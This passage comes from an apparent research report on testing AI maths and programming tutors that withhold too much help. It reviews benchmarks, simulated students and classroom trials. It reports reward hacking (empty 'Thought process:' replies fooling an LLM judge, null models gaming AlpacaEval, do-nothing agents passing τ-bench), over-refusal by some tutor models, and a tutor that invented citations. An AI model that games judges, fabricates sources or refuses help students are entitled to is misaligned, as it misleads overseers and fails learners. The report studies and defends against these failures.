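The trained tutor's behaviour then needs checking, and *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, offers a benchmark for this. The benchmark, TutorMoments, is built from real tutoring transcripts in which experienced teachers picked out moments when a tutor should either make the work more accessible or demand more of the student. An AI tutor takes over at one of these moments and continues with a simulated student, and a language model sorts the tutor's actions into 13 types.

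Macina and colleagues used 100 of these moments to compare their 27B model before and after training. Neither version received special instructions about the benchmark.

| Type of move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Requests for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encouragement and check-ins | 1.7% | 2.0% |

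The two kinds of question rose from about a third of the tutor's moves to almost two-thirds. Nothing in the reward refers to either kind, but it still favours them, because the tutor's explanations disappear before the test while explanations the student writes in reply to a question remain.

Much of this looks like good teaching. TutorMoments defines a guiding question as one that leads the student towards a specific answer or next move, unlike a stock question. In one printed example, the student needs the third term of a sequence that starts 2, 6 and triples each time. The trained tutor asks for the second term, then for the rule in the problem, then how to get the next term from 6. Each question directs the student to something useful, and the student reaches 18, though the steps may be too small.

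The benchmark scores also improved. At moments that called for support, the tutor gave it without helping too much 96% of the time, up from 60%. It avoided excessive help in 76% of all moments, up from 52%. A tutor that refused to help would do well on the second measure but badly on the first.

However, explanations fell to 3.9% of moves, so the tutor may have little left to offer a beginner when questions fail. The TutorMoments replays are too short to show whether this happens, with only three tutor messages and two student messages each. TutorMoments also has no category for questions that add nothing, so it might count some stock questions as guiding ones.

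The trained tutor also sent more messages per dialogue on the held-out maths problems, averaging 9.5 out of a possible 11, compared with 7.1 before training. The share of dialogues that ran out of turns rose from about 14% to 47%. EDUARDO doesn't penalise extra turns, and the tutor's instructions tell it to deepen the student's understanding even when she can already solve the problem. The extra messages may be worthwhile follow-up questions, or the tutor may be making no progress with students who are stuck. Neither the message counts nor Gemini's teaching score can distinguish these cases. The scoring rubric calls for the smallest hint that gets the student moving, but its warning list of seven faults doesn't include giving too little help.

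The tutor's use of independent work, in which it steps back and lets the student do a task alone, fell to zero. Macina and colleagues think this is because the benefits of independent work appear over several problems, while each training dialogue covers only one. That may be right, although a practice problem the student solved would stay visible in the test and could well help her there. Either way, the tutor dropped the last stage of good tutoring, in which a student who has had help tries something with less help. A designer could let each training dialogue cover several problems and test the student after the last one.

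The benchmark scores should be treated as comparisons between tutors, not as absolute measures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83% for appropriate support in the test by Macina and colleagues but only 62% in the original test by Zhang and colleagues, which used a different simulated student, a different judge and more moments. With instructions describing what the benchmark rewards, Opus did better than the trained tutor, EDUARDO, making appropriate demands on students who were ready for more in 92% of cases, compared with 67%.

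### Students who never get bored

A real student who has answered six unhelpful questions may get annoyed, start guessing or close the window. EDUARDO's simulated student does none of these things. Its instructions tell it to collaborate because the teacher has more experience and a scored test is coming. The reward can therefore reflect that the student learned nothing from those questions, but not that they would make a real student want to stop. This seems to matter, since Ahtisham and colleagues found in the chemistry logs that students who dropped out early had been caught in repeated questions about concepts.

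The problem is common to simulated students. Research summarised in *TutorCaseBench* (2026) and *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found that they rarely express frustration, accept feedback without resistance and lack emotional responsiveness. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated student a description of the real student's mood and misconceptions and let it read how the original session went, but it still tended to learn unnaturally well.

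Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, measured the gap using real online chats between maths tutors and middle-school students. At each student turn, they had a model predict the student's message and compared the prediction with the real one. One of the models was GPT-4.1, with almost the same student instructions that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used.

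When imitating a real student, GPT-4.1 chose the same kind of action as the student, such as answering or asking for information, in 50% of turns. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on real dialogues did so in 68%. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2% of the time, and the trained model 5%. Prompted models also gave too many correct answers and too few brief acknowledgements or off-topic remarks. Some real students consistently seemed helpless, but the models wrote in much the same way whichever student they were imitating.

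Scarlatos and colleagues didn't measure emotion, so even their better simulated students might not react realistically to a tutor that withholds help. They warn that training tutors on unrepresentative students could make the tutors worse, and recommend trials with real students before wide release. EDUARDO's student makes its own mistakes instead of acting out someone else's, which avoids one of these problems, but its mistakes may still differ from the ones children make.

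Developers can build some disengagement into the simulated student. Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, used logs from a maths platform to define several states, including wheel-spinning, going off task and "gaming the system" (guessing quickly or clicking through hints to reach the answer). When they told their simulated student to be engaged, its rate of correct answers differed from that of real wheel-spinning students by 51 percentage points. Telling it to behave like a wheel-spinning student cut the difference to 18 points.

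Their work also shows that a tutor could easily mistake an earnest student for one who only wants the answer. Two people labelled sessions from summaries of the logs. Of 21 sessions that the automatic rules had classed as gaming, both people classed only 9 as gaming and 7 as wheel-spinning. A tutor that withheld help whenever such rules detected gaming would withhold it from some of the students who most needed it.

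None of these simulated states includes leaving for good. A designer could add a chance that the student quits after each message that gives her nothing to work with, and count an abandoned dialogue as a gain of zero. If that chance were 10%, 43% of students would remain after eight such messages, and an unaided gain of 0.13 would shrink to about 0.06. The 10% is invented, and a designer would need real logs to set it. The designer would also have to keep the gates, because telling an impatient student the answer may be the easiest way to stop her from leaving.

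## Testing a tutor for too little help

Simulated students rarely get annoyed or leave, so a tutor can earn good training scores while giving a stuck student very little help. Designers therefore need to test specifically for over-withholding, and the test that takes the least work can be run before any training.

### Running trivial tutors through the reward

The test uses three scripted tutors that cannot teach anything:

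- a refuser, which answers every message with "I can't give answers"
- a stock questioner, which always asks some version of "What do you think comes next?"
- an encourager, which only writes things like "You're doing well, keep going!"

The designer scores each script with the complete reward on perhaps 100 of the training problems, using the same student model and judge that training will use. Teachers tutor the same simulated student on the same problems. If any script outscores good human tutoring, the reward is exploitable, because training could raise the score by making the tutor less useful.

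The human tutoring used for comparison has to be good. Macina and colleagues point out that roughly 29% of the human tutors' moves in the TutorMoments transcripts were telling answers or solving the problem jointly with the student. A tutor that refuses to help may outscore a teacher who gives away answers without this revealing a fault in the reward. The designer should have experienced teachers choose the dialogues for comparison, and should read the ones in which a script won.

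An average over all problems can also hide those where refusing scores higher than good tutoring. Suppose λ is 0.75 in the reward of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, and the judge again wrongly rejects 30% of good dialogues but only 2% of empty ones. If good tutoring raises the solve rate to 60%, it scores 0.60 − 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.375. A tutor that refuses to help, leaving the solve rate at 25%, gets the 0.1 bonus for ending early and scores slightly less, 0.25 + 0.1 − 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.335. But on a problem that the student fails with or without help, good tutoring scores −0.225 and refusing scores 0.085.

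GRPO compares dialogues about the same problem, so this reward would favour refusals on the problems that students find hardest. Hard problems are common in training. For 38.9% of the problems in the set that Macina and colleagues used, the simulated student succeeded less than a tenth of the time before tutoring. Good tutoring will help the student solve some of these, but the designer should still compare scores on hard problems separately.

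The stock questioner needs to vary its wording. EDUARDO's correctness gate, for example, would reject a script with one fixed question, and the designer might wrongly conclude that the reward was safe.

### Precedents for rewarding nothing

Trivial systems have scored well on other tests. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of replies. The researchers designed the reply to cheat the judge, so an ordinary stock question wouldn't do nearly as well.

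A model can learn to give empty replies during training without anyone designing them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged a model's answers against a reference answer. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. The researchers then tried the same openers on other judges. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B marked "Thought process:" as correct 67.0% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and 0.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A larger judge is therefore not always safer, and taking a majority of several verdicts didn't reliably help.

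Further training helped the judge reject empty openers. The first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions were labelled as wrong answers and added to its training data. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the empty openers in the test, although none of them appeared in the new data. If a tutor's judge accepts trivial dialogues, a designer could try the same remedy and leave some scripts out of the training data to test the result.

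Tests that check outcomes instead of asking a judge can also reward doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents mainly by inspecting a database after they finish. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. For example, when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should leave the database unchanged, and an agent that never replies does so too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the scorer correctly gave zero to a run with one corrupted database entry, but still passed an empty run on 5 of 115 retail tasks. Leak rates have the same weakness, because a tutor that writes nothing never leaks an answer.

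### The tutor that sent empty messages

Before training, the smallest model that Macina and colleagues tested often sent students empty messages by accident. The model reasons privately before each reply, and its reasoning used up the whole token allowance for the turn.

| 4B model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor messages per dialogue | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Empty messages | 70.0% | 3.7% |
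| Dialogues with leakage | 17% | 31% |
| Gain on the new problem | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Teaching score (1 to 5) | 2.26 | 3.66 |

Leakage alone makes this tutor look worse after training because it doesn't account for how little the untrained model wrote. The untrained model sent only about 1.3 messages containing text per dialogue, compared with about 7.9 for the trained one. When it did write something, the untrained model was much more likely to leak, with one leaking dialogue for every 8 such messages, compared with one for every 26 after training.

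Macina and colleagues mark a tutor's results as unreliable if more than 15% of its messages are empty. A designer could also report the share of empty messages beside every leak rate, and count messages such as "Keep going!" as empty.

### Testing earnest students and answer-seekers separately

A tutor should treat an earnest student differently from an answer-seeker, who wants only the solution. One way to test this is to script the students in pairs, with the same problem and the same mistake. For example, both show the line 3x − 2 = 12, but the earnest student asks what went wrong and the answer-seeker writes "just tell me x".

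The tutor succeeds with an answer-seeker if it doesn't give away the solution, and with an earnest student if it helps her enough to take the next step herself. With the earnest student, refusing to help and giving away the solution both count as failures. Suppose a designer tests two tutors on 100 students of each kind.

| Tutor | Answer-seekers who got the solution | Success with answer-seekers | Success with earnest students | Average of the two rates |
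|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 |

Tutor A leaks less, but tutor B has a clearly higher average. The samples also provide much stronger evidence of a difference in help than in leaks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in leaks runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points, while the interval for help starts at 33. A tutor that always refused would score 1.0 with answer-seekers and 0 with earnest students, for an average of 0.5.

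Averaging the two rates gives a different result from pooling all the students. If the test had 180 answer-seekers and only 20 earnest students, tutor A would succeed with 92.2% of all students and tutor B with 89.5%, so tutor A would score higher despite failing most earnest students. Pooling is an easy mistake to make because many tests of tutors concentrate on attempts to extract answers.

The average weights both errors equally, but a designer may have reasons to care more about leaks, for instance in graded homework. For tutor A to score better here, though, a leak to an answer-seeker would have to matter at least 5.6 times as much as a failure to help an earnest student (0.45 ÷ 0.08). Two very different tutors can also get the same average, so the designer should report both rates next to it.

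Withholding more help doesn't necessarily make a tutor less likely to give away the answer. When Hou and colleagues gave 131 adults three Python tasks, the tutor that only asked questions eventually gave the full answer in one in six sessions, compared with one in sixteen for the tutor that increased its help after each failure. Test conversations should therefore run long enough for students to push back several times.

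The earnest group should include students who are stuck in different ways. For their replay of real chemistry sessions, Ahtisham and colleagues drew 50 wrong or incomplete answers, 50 hesitant ones and 50 requests for help. A tutor can easily mistake a message such as "idk" for answer-seeking, and a test without such messages would miss the tutors that do. It also helps to include a few earnest students who ask for the answer outright after several failed attempts.

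### What SHAPE counts as helpful

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, also split students into two groups, but by what they know. Their benchmark covers linear algebra. For each question, a map of 211 concepts shows what a student must have mastered to solve it, and each test case pairs the question with a student who has mastered some or all of these concepts. The tutor's instructions list what the student knows and what she lacks. It replies once, and the benchmark gives three scores:

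- safety = the share of students with gaps from whom the tutor withholds the solution
- helpfulness = the share of students with no gaps to whom the tutor gives the solution
- pedagogy = among the withheld replies to students with gaps, the share that ask about a concept the student lacks

The table gives results for ordinary questions. The last column is safety multiplied by the share of withheld replies that failed on pedagogy. It estimates how many students with gaps got neither the solution nor a relevant question.

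| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Pedagogy | Neither solution nor relevant question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2% | 100% | 96.4% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.8% | 99.4% | 79.0% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.9% | 38.6% | 84.5% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 17.9% | 83.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99.3% | 1.1% | 70.3% | 29% |

The helpfulness score reveals a serious fault in the last three models. They were instructed to answer directly once a student had mastered everything, but they mostly withheld the answer. Zhao, Yu and colleagues call this over-refusal in Flash-Lite and Haiku. A test of safety alone would have ranked Flash-Lite first. These models are from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

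But the helpfulness score covers only students who need no teaching. The student who hasn't learned how brackets work has a gap, so refusing her counts as safe. A tutor that answered every student without gaps and told the rest "I can't give answers" would score 100% on both safety and helpfulness. Only the pedagogy score would show that it taught nobody. A good hint to a student without gaps also counts as unhelpful because it isn't the solution, so a low helpfulness score doesn't always mean that the tutor withheld too much.

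The pedagogy score should catch "What do you think comes next?", since the question names no concept. It could miss a stock question with the concept filled in, such as "What do you know about the dot product?" That question targets what the student lacks, so she may be unable to answer it. The benchmark also tests only one reply at a time, so it can't show what the tutor does after she says she doesn't know.

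### Measuring help in a transcript

To see what happens after a failed hint, a designer has to measure whole conversations. Ahtisham and colleagues provide workable definitions of being stuck. A student message counts as stuck if it contains a wrong, incomplete or hesitant answer or a request for help. An unbroken run of such messages is an episode, and the student recovers when her next message is completely correct. Within each episode, four measures describe how the tutor responds:

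1. Turns until new information: the number of tutor replies up to and including the first that gives the student something she can use and hasn't already had.
2. Repeated questions: the share of the tutor's questions that ask for the same thing as an earlier one, however the tutor words them.
3. Hint specificity: the level of each reply on a hint ladder.
4. Change of help after failed attempts: the share of failed attempts after which the tutor's next reply is more specific.

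Pisan's eight-rung ladder can be used for the last two. He wrote it for programming courses, so the right-hand column below adapts it to the bracket student.

| Rung | What the tutor may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "Good start, keep going." |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem | "You need the x that makes 3(x − 2) equal 12." |
| H2 | Point to the relevant concept | "Look back at multiplying out brackets." |
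| H3 | Ask a leading question about the very next step | "What does the 3 multiply inside the bracket?" |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words | "Multiply every term in the bracket by the number outside." |
| H5 | Work through a different problem | "5(y − 1) = 10 becomes 5y − 5 = 10, so y = 3." |
| H6 | Give an outline with the key parts blank | "3x − __ = 12, so 3x = __" |
| H7 | Show the full solution | "3x − 6 = 12, so x = 6." |

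Now suppose that two tutors each send her four replies and she stays stuck after the first three.

| Reply | Tutor C | Rung | Tutor D | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What do you think comes next?" | H0 | "How did you get your second line?" | H0 |
| 2 | "What could you try now?" | H0 | "What does the 3 multiply inside the bracket?" | H3 |
| 3 | "How might you continue?" | H0 | "Multiply every term in the bracket by the number outside." | H4 |
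| 4 | "What does the 3 multiply inside the bracket?" | H3 | "5(y − 1) = 10 becomes 5y − 5 = 10. Now try yours." | H5 |

Neither tutor gives away the solution, so both would have the same leak rate. But tutor C gives no new information until its fourth reply, and two of its four questions are repeats. Its help becomes more specific after one in three failed attempts. Tutor D gives new information in its second reply, repeats nothing and becomes more specific after every failed attempt. D's opening question is a pump, like AutoTutor's, so it isn't a fault at the start of an episode.

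Contingent tutoring also calls for less help after a success. Hou and colleagues turned the idea into an exact rule for their tutor, CoMeT:

- next rung = 1 if the student used the last piece of help
- next rung = current rung + 1 if the tutor gave help and the student didn't use it
- next rung = current rung otherwise

After a fixed number of rungs, CoMeT gives the answer to that one decision and moves on. A designer can apply the rule to any tutor's transcripts by counting how often the tutor's help changed in the direction the rule calls for. Students' replies may need some interpretation, because students often fixed their program or wrote about something else instead of answering CoMeT's question. A measure that counted only direct answers would miss some successes.

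Sorting replies by type doesn't replace reading them. In one session that Ahtisham and colleagues replayed, a student thought that the average atomic mass of a cobalt sample was greater than the mass of either isotope in it. The tutor instructed not to give answers asked how she would write the fraction of one isotope if x stood for the fraction of the other. The question supplied the start of an equation, but under the coding scheme it counted only as a follow-up question, not as a hint. It also didn't explain why an average can't exceed both values.

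Counting the different combinations of moves can still give a quick warning. Across 150 moments when a student was stuck, that tutor used only 3 combinations, while the tutor with detailed instructions used 51. A tutor that responds in almost the same way to an error, a hesitant answer and a request for help probably isn't adapting to the student.

Recovery rates need similar care. When the tutor first responded to a stuck student by checking her understanding, her next answer was completely correct only 10.9% of the time. Ahtisham and colleagues think the rate is low partly because a question such as "Does that make sense?" invites a "yes", which can't count as a correct answer. A fairer measure would use the next message in which the student attempts some work.

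### Pisan's ceiling and gates

Pisan (August 2026) built his ladder into a working tutor for two university courses on data structures. On every turn, ordinary program code sets a help ceiling, the highest rung the tutor may use. The code reads the student's mastery record but never her messages, so she can't persuade the tutor to exceed the ceiling. Low mastery raises the ceiling. A student who shows faulty code gets a ceiling of at least H4, and one who is taking an exam gets almost no help. The tutor can use H7 only if an instructor allows it. A filter then removes solution code from the reply, and an LLM judge checks risky replies, which it can allow, send back for revision or block.

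The system has to pass four acceptance gates.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| G1 | No solution code reaches the student in tests designed to extract it |
| G2 | The judge sends back at most 5% of replies to earnest students who ask for help with code, and the system blocks or cuts none |
| G3 | At least 95% of replies under pressure stay at or below the ceiling and leak no code, according to a stronger model |
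| G4 | No student passes an exam by manipulating the system or through a grading failure |

In G2, Pisan rightly treats over-blocking as a failure rather than a safe fallback, because students who are refused too often will go back to unrestricted chatbots. A tutor that protected its solutions by having most of its honest help blocked would fail his test, despite an excellent score for preventing leaks.

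Pisan tested G2 and G3 with scripted students. One was earnest and stuck, while the others demanded code, falsely claimed permission to see it or tried to override the tutor's instructions. Each run had about two dozen turns and cost less than a dollar.

| Run | Earnest turns sent back (G2) | Replies within the ceiling (G3) | Main changes since the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54%, or about 77% after correction | |
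| 2 | 43% | 96% | Auditing model sees the tutor's sources; stricter code filter; ceiling of at least H4 for faulty code |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | Tutor cites only sources it has retrieved; the H4 minimum covers any turn about code; judge's reasons recorded |
| Final | 0% | 100% | Low-rung replies don't name the bug; general programming facts need no source |

The correction in the first run concerned the auditing model, which had marked genuine citations as unsupported because it didn't have the course materials the tutor was citing. This error caused half of the apparent breaches of the ceiling.

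The 43% revision rate was harder to explain, and it didn't change until Pisan recorded the judge's reasons. Two-thirds of the remaining revisions were for invented citations. The tutor's instructions told it to ground every claim about the course in retrieved material, and when it had retrieved nothing relevant, it made up a source. The other third were for code above the ceiling. The system had classed "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question instead of an attempt, so the H4 minimum hadn't applied. Only this misclassification caused over-withholding, because it left the ceiling too low for an honest request. The fall from 43% to 0% therefore doesn't mean that 43% of earnest turns started to receive more help.

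The samples are also small. With about two dozen turns in a run, 43% of the earnest ones probably means three out of seven or six out of fourteen. If the judge sends back none of fourteen replies, the true rate could still be as high as 19%, and if it sends back none of seven, the rate could be as high as 35%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a designer would need about 59 earnest turns with no revisions, which would cost only a few dollars at Pisan's prices. Pisan says that these runs are no substitute for real students and claims no effect on learning.

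### A stock questioner at the four gates

The stock questioner passes G1 because it never writes code. For G3, an encouraging question with no content is at the bottom of the ladder, below almost any ceiling. The auditing model may flag the tutor for ignoring its assigned teaching move, such as giving an analogy, but Pisan treats that as a matter of teaching quality and excludes it from G3. G4 concerns exams, which the tutor's questions don't affect.

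The stock questioner would probably also pass G2, the gate that protects earnest students. G2 measures how often the system interferes with the tutor's help, and the stock questioner offers none. The reported reasons for revision were code above the ceiling and unsupported claims, and a stock question contains neither. The judge also compares the draft only with the rules for the turn and the retrieved sources, without seeing the student's message. This protects the judge from manipulation but prevents it from assessing whether the reply is useful to the student.

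On debugging turns, the tutor had been telling students things like "you wrote less-than-or-equal where you need less-than". In the last change before the final run, Pisan changed the instructions so that low-rung replies point to the area of the bug and ask one leading question, without naming the bug. This may well be better teaching, but it gives students less help, and none of the gates would have detected it if they had been given too little.

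A fifth gate could set a minimum level of help. For example, after an earnest student has failed twice, the tutor's next reply would have to address her mistake and be no more than one rung below the ceiling. Checking the rung needs no new data, because the system already logs the ceiling and the rung used on every turn. Checking that the reply addresses her mistake needs a judge that reads the student's messages, because an automatic label might place "What do you think comes next?" at H3, as a question about the next step. The designer can test the new gate by confirming that the refuser, the stock questioner and the encourager all fail it.

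## Checking how real students respond

Scripted tests don't show how real students will respond to a tutor. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) tested how beginner programmers react to tutors that differ in how much they tell students and how much they can see.

### Four versions of one programming tutor

The experiment involved 132 students in an introductory Python course at a large US university. They had a week to complete three short tasks: write a function that checks whether a number is prime, fix one that looks for repeated values in a list, and fix one that adds up the numbers around a cell in a 10×10 grid. The faulty grid code tried to read cells beyond the edge.

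The researchers randomly assigned each student one of four tutors, all running on GPT-4o. Two were Socratic and could guide students only through targeted questions. The other two were direct and gave brief explanations, but they also had instructions not to write complete code. One tutor of each style had access to the problem and the student's current code, while the other had only the chat.

None of the tutors in this experiment was free to hand over solutions. The experiment compared explaining with only asking questions, so it is more informative about over-withholding than a comparison with an unrestricted chatbot would be.

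| Tutor | "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | Messages per problem | Characters per message | Students who fully explained the grid bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with context | 4.27 | 4.1 | 81 | 67% |
| Direct, without context | 4.16 | 4.7 | 126 | 61% |
| Socratic, with context | 3.53 | 5.1 | 54 | 48% |
| Socratic, without context | 4.12 | 11.1 | 69 | 50% |

The differences in ratings, number of messages and message length were statistically significant. Students also rated how stressful they found the tutor and how well it helped them understand the problems, but those ratings did not differ significantly. Almost all the students (128 of 132) passed every test, so the task scores could not show whether one tutor helped more than another.

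The last column comes closest to measuring learning. Straight after the tasks, students saw the faulty grid code again and had to find the error and explain their fix. Roughly 64% of those with a direct tutor did so fully, compared with 49% of those with a Socratic one. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 32 percentage points. The result doesn't support the idea that students who only get questions understand more, but it doesn't rule it out. Students had just fixed this bug, so the question could have missed an advantage that appears later or on new problems.

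Twenty students said they had also used another chatbot. They made up 23% of the group with the Socratic tutor with context (7 of 30) and between 9% and 15% of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). When the researchers asked why, 17 answers mentioned inadequate guidance and four mentioned going in circles. One student complained of a Socratic tutor's "circle reasoning", meaning it kept answering questions with more questions. This sounds like Socratic stonewalling, although we can't tell from a complaint alone whether the questions were empty.

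### What context changes

Context saved students a lot of typing. Multiplying the averages suggests that students with the Socratic tutor wrote roughly 770 characters per problem without context and 280 with it. With the direct tutor, they wrote roughly 590 without context and 330 with it.

Yet context didn't make students like the Socratic tutor more. They rated the version without context almost as highly as the direct tutors, despite sending it more than twice as many messages. They gave the lowest rating to the version with context, which needed only about one more message per problem than the direct tutor with context. The number of messages was therefore a poor guide to which Socratic tutor students preferred.

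One possible reason is that the Socratic tutor had less to hold back when it lacked context. Without the student's code, it often had to ask what she had done, and she may have found this reasonable. Describing her program may also have helped her think. But if a tutor can see the faulty line and still asks how she is handling the edges of the grid, she may feel that it is keeping something from her. Eastwood and colleagues similarly conclude that a tutor with full context can still fail students if it remains rigidly Socratic, but the experiment did not test why the ratings differed.

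The Socratic tutor without context needs to be given the code, while the one with context needs to be allowed to use that context, for example by naming the line to check after a question has failed.

### LearnLM with a human editor

Letting experienced tutors intervene is another way to find out when real students need something different. Google and the education company Eedi did this in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The students worked through short multiple-choice maths units on Eedi's platform. The researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to receive a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question in a unit wrong. The other 74 got a live chat instead, and the platform chose at random whether a human tutor ran it alone or supervised LearnLM.

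In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor could approve, edit or replace it. LearnLM had instructions to be Socratic and not give the answer. It also had the correct answer and an explanation of the misconception behind the student's choice.

After a supervised LearnLM session, students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint. The 95% credible interval for LearnLM's lead over human tutors runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so LearnLM probably did better but may not have. Still, these results differ sharply from the small gains LearnLM produced with a simulated student in tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues.

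Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of the 926 they edited or replaced, they changed 44.3% (about 11% of all drafts) to adjust the pace of the conversation. All five tutors the researchers interviewed brought up pacing as a problem. One said that students often got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question", so she overrode the model.

Most of these students were not stuck, however. The tutors typically stepped in after a student had found the right answer, to let her move on. In one case, LearnLM's draft contained congratulations and a request to explain why option A was correct. The tutor replaced the request with one line explaining that, after subtracting 3, the student had to multiply the whole expression p − 3 by 4. The request was for more work from a student who had already succeeded, so it was not over-withholding.

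LearnLM's extra question could be justified, because a student who has ruled out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly on her second attempt. LearnLM's instructions allowed it either to send her back to the lesson or to question her further in case she had guessed. The trial does not show whether students were worse off when tutors skipped this check.

Another edit corrected something closer to over-withholding. LearnLM had asked a student reading a graph what subtracting 0 from 20 told her "in this context". The tutor changed this to "So how many students are in the class?", which is still a question but names the quantity she needs.

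The 66.2% measures LearnLM and a human editor together, because tutors removed many of the questions that would have annoyed students. A designer who releases a similar tutor without supervision shouldn't expect the same result. The edits would make good test cases, because each pairs a reply that an experienced tutor thought wrong for that moment with the one the tutor sent instead.

### When students sidestep guidance

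Most tutors work without an editor, and researchers have to judge students' reactions from logs. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 conversations from university courses. One of their measures, the scaffolding resistance score, is the average of students' responses to messages in which the AI tries to guide them rather than answer them. A language model sorts each response into one of four categories. Engaging with the guidance scores 0, mixing engagement with resistance scores 0.25, sidestepping the guidance scores 0.5, and demanding the answer or showing frustration scores 1. An average of 0.33 could mean that students rejected one attempt in three outright and engaged with the rest, or that they sidestepped two in three and engaged with the rest.

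Two optional tutors served the same second-year biochemistry course, one after the other. The first, DrMattTabolism, scored 0.156, and the second, DrNucleicAlice, scored 0.326. Kobler and colleagues describe the second as the stricter Socratic tutor and attribute the increase partly to that strictness.

The printed prompts make that explanation doubtful. DrMattTabolism had instructions to avoid direct answers and use guiding questions, but none for what to do if a student remained stuck. DrNucleicAlice had instructions to give a stuck student hints, then explain the answer if the hints didn't help. DrNucleicAlice's instructions were therefore better for stuck students. It may not have followed them, but timing is another possible explanation. Students used it in the second half of the semester, and 59.7% of its use fell in a single exam week. Kobler and colleagues also mention end-of-semester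 pressure as a likely cause.

A more important weakness for a designer is that the model classifies a student's response using only that response and the tutor's message just before it. Suppose the student with 3x − 2 = 12 has answered the tutor's question "What do you think comes next?" three times and now writes "please just tell me what the 3 does". She scores 1 for resistance, the same as a student who demands the answer in her first message. The tutor's stonewalling can therefore look like the student's fault. Showing the model the whole conversation, and first asking it whether the guidance gave the student anything new, would reduce this risk.

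In a computer science course where students could use an unrestricted assistant, the resistance score was 0.223, almost the same as the 0.227 for tutors that hold back answers. Some students will avoid guidance however good it is, so a designer should compare resistance between two versions of a tutor instead of aiming for zero.

### Why students stop, or never start

Surveys can add reasons that logs don't record. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) studied a Socratic tutor over a semester-long cybersecurity course at Arizona State University. Students had to break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. The tutor could see their terminal and latest file but didn't have the solutions.

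Of 293 students who answered the survey, 168 had stopped using the tutor or cut back. These were the main reasons they gave.

| Reason | Students |
|---|---|
| Bad at harder challenges | 77 |
| Repetitive responses | 28 |
| Wrong or misleading information | 20 |
| Preferred other resources | 13 |
| Had outgrown the tutor | 11 |
| Worried about their own learning | 10 |
| Vague responses | 9 |

The complaints that most resemble over-withholding, repetition and vagueness, came from at most 37 of the 168 students. The largest group is harder to interpret, because a tutor may fail on a hard challenge either because it refuses to share what it knows or because it doesn't know. Tompkins and colleagues think both the Socratic prompt and missing information contributed. In modules where a failed attempt produced an uninformative error, the tutor had little to work from and gave generic advice, which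 relaxing a leak penalty would not improve.

Only 3.5% of these students' 142,526 messages asked for the full solution. Some came after a long effort, such as one from a student who had already sent 13 messages about debugging. Another student repeated the request with small variations until the tutor gave enough information to solve the challenge. Refusing without offering a useful alternative can therefore teach students to keep asking.

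Poor use of the tutor did not explain the complaints either. Tompkins and colleagues classed longer conversations as proactive if students asked focused questions, or reactive if they mostly pasted in code and errors for the tutor to interpret. Students whose conversations were more often proactive did not find the tutor more useful, and they trusted it less.

A different problem with Khanmigo was that many students rarely used it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools that made Khanmigo part of daily remedial maths sessions. According to the summary in *Turning Errors into Successes*, nearly every student tried it, but the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and engaged with it in 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores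 rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other research found for Khan Academy practice without generative AI.

Khanmigo is designed to guide students rather than give answers, but the trial's usage figures can't show whether this is why students used it so little. They may have tried it, got an unhelpful question and given up. They may also have had little interest in remedial maths, or not thought to ask for help after a mistake.

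Having to ask first seems a particularly likely cause. Khanmigo waited for students to start a conversation, whereas the UK platform and the tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* started one after a wrong answer. Neither of those two experiments compared automatic help with help on request, though. The UK students also had a trained human in every chat, and the adults in the other experiment were paid $4 for completing the session. A school could test this by randomly assigning students to the same tutor with or without an automatic start.

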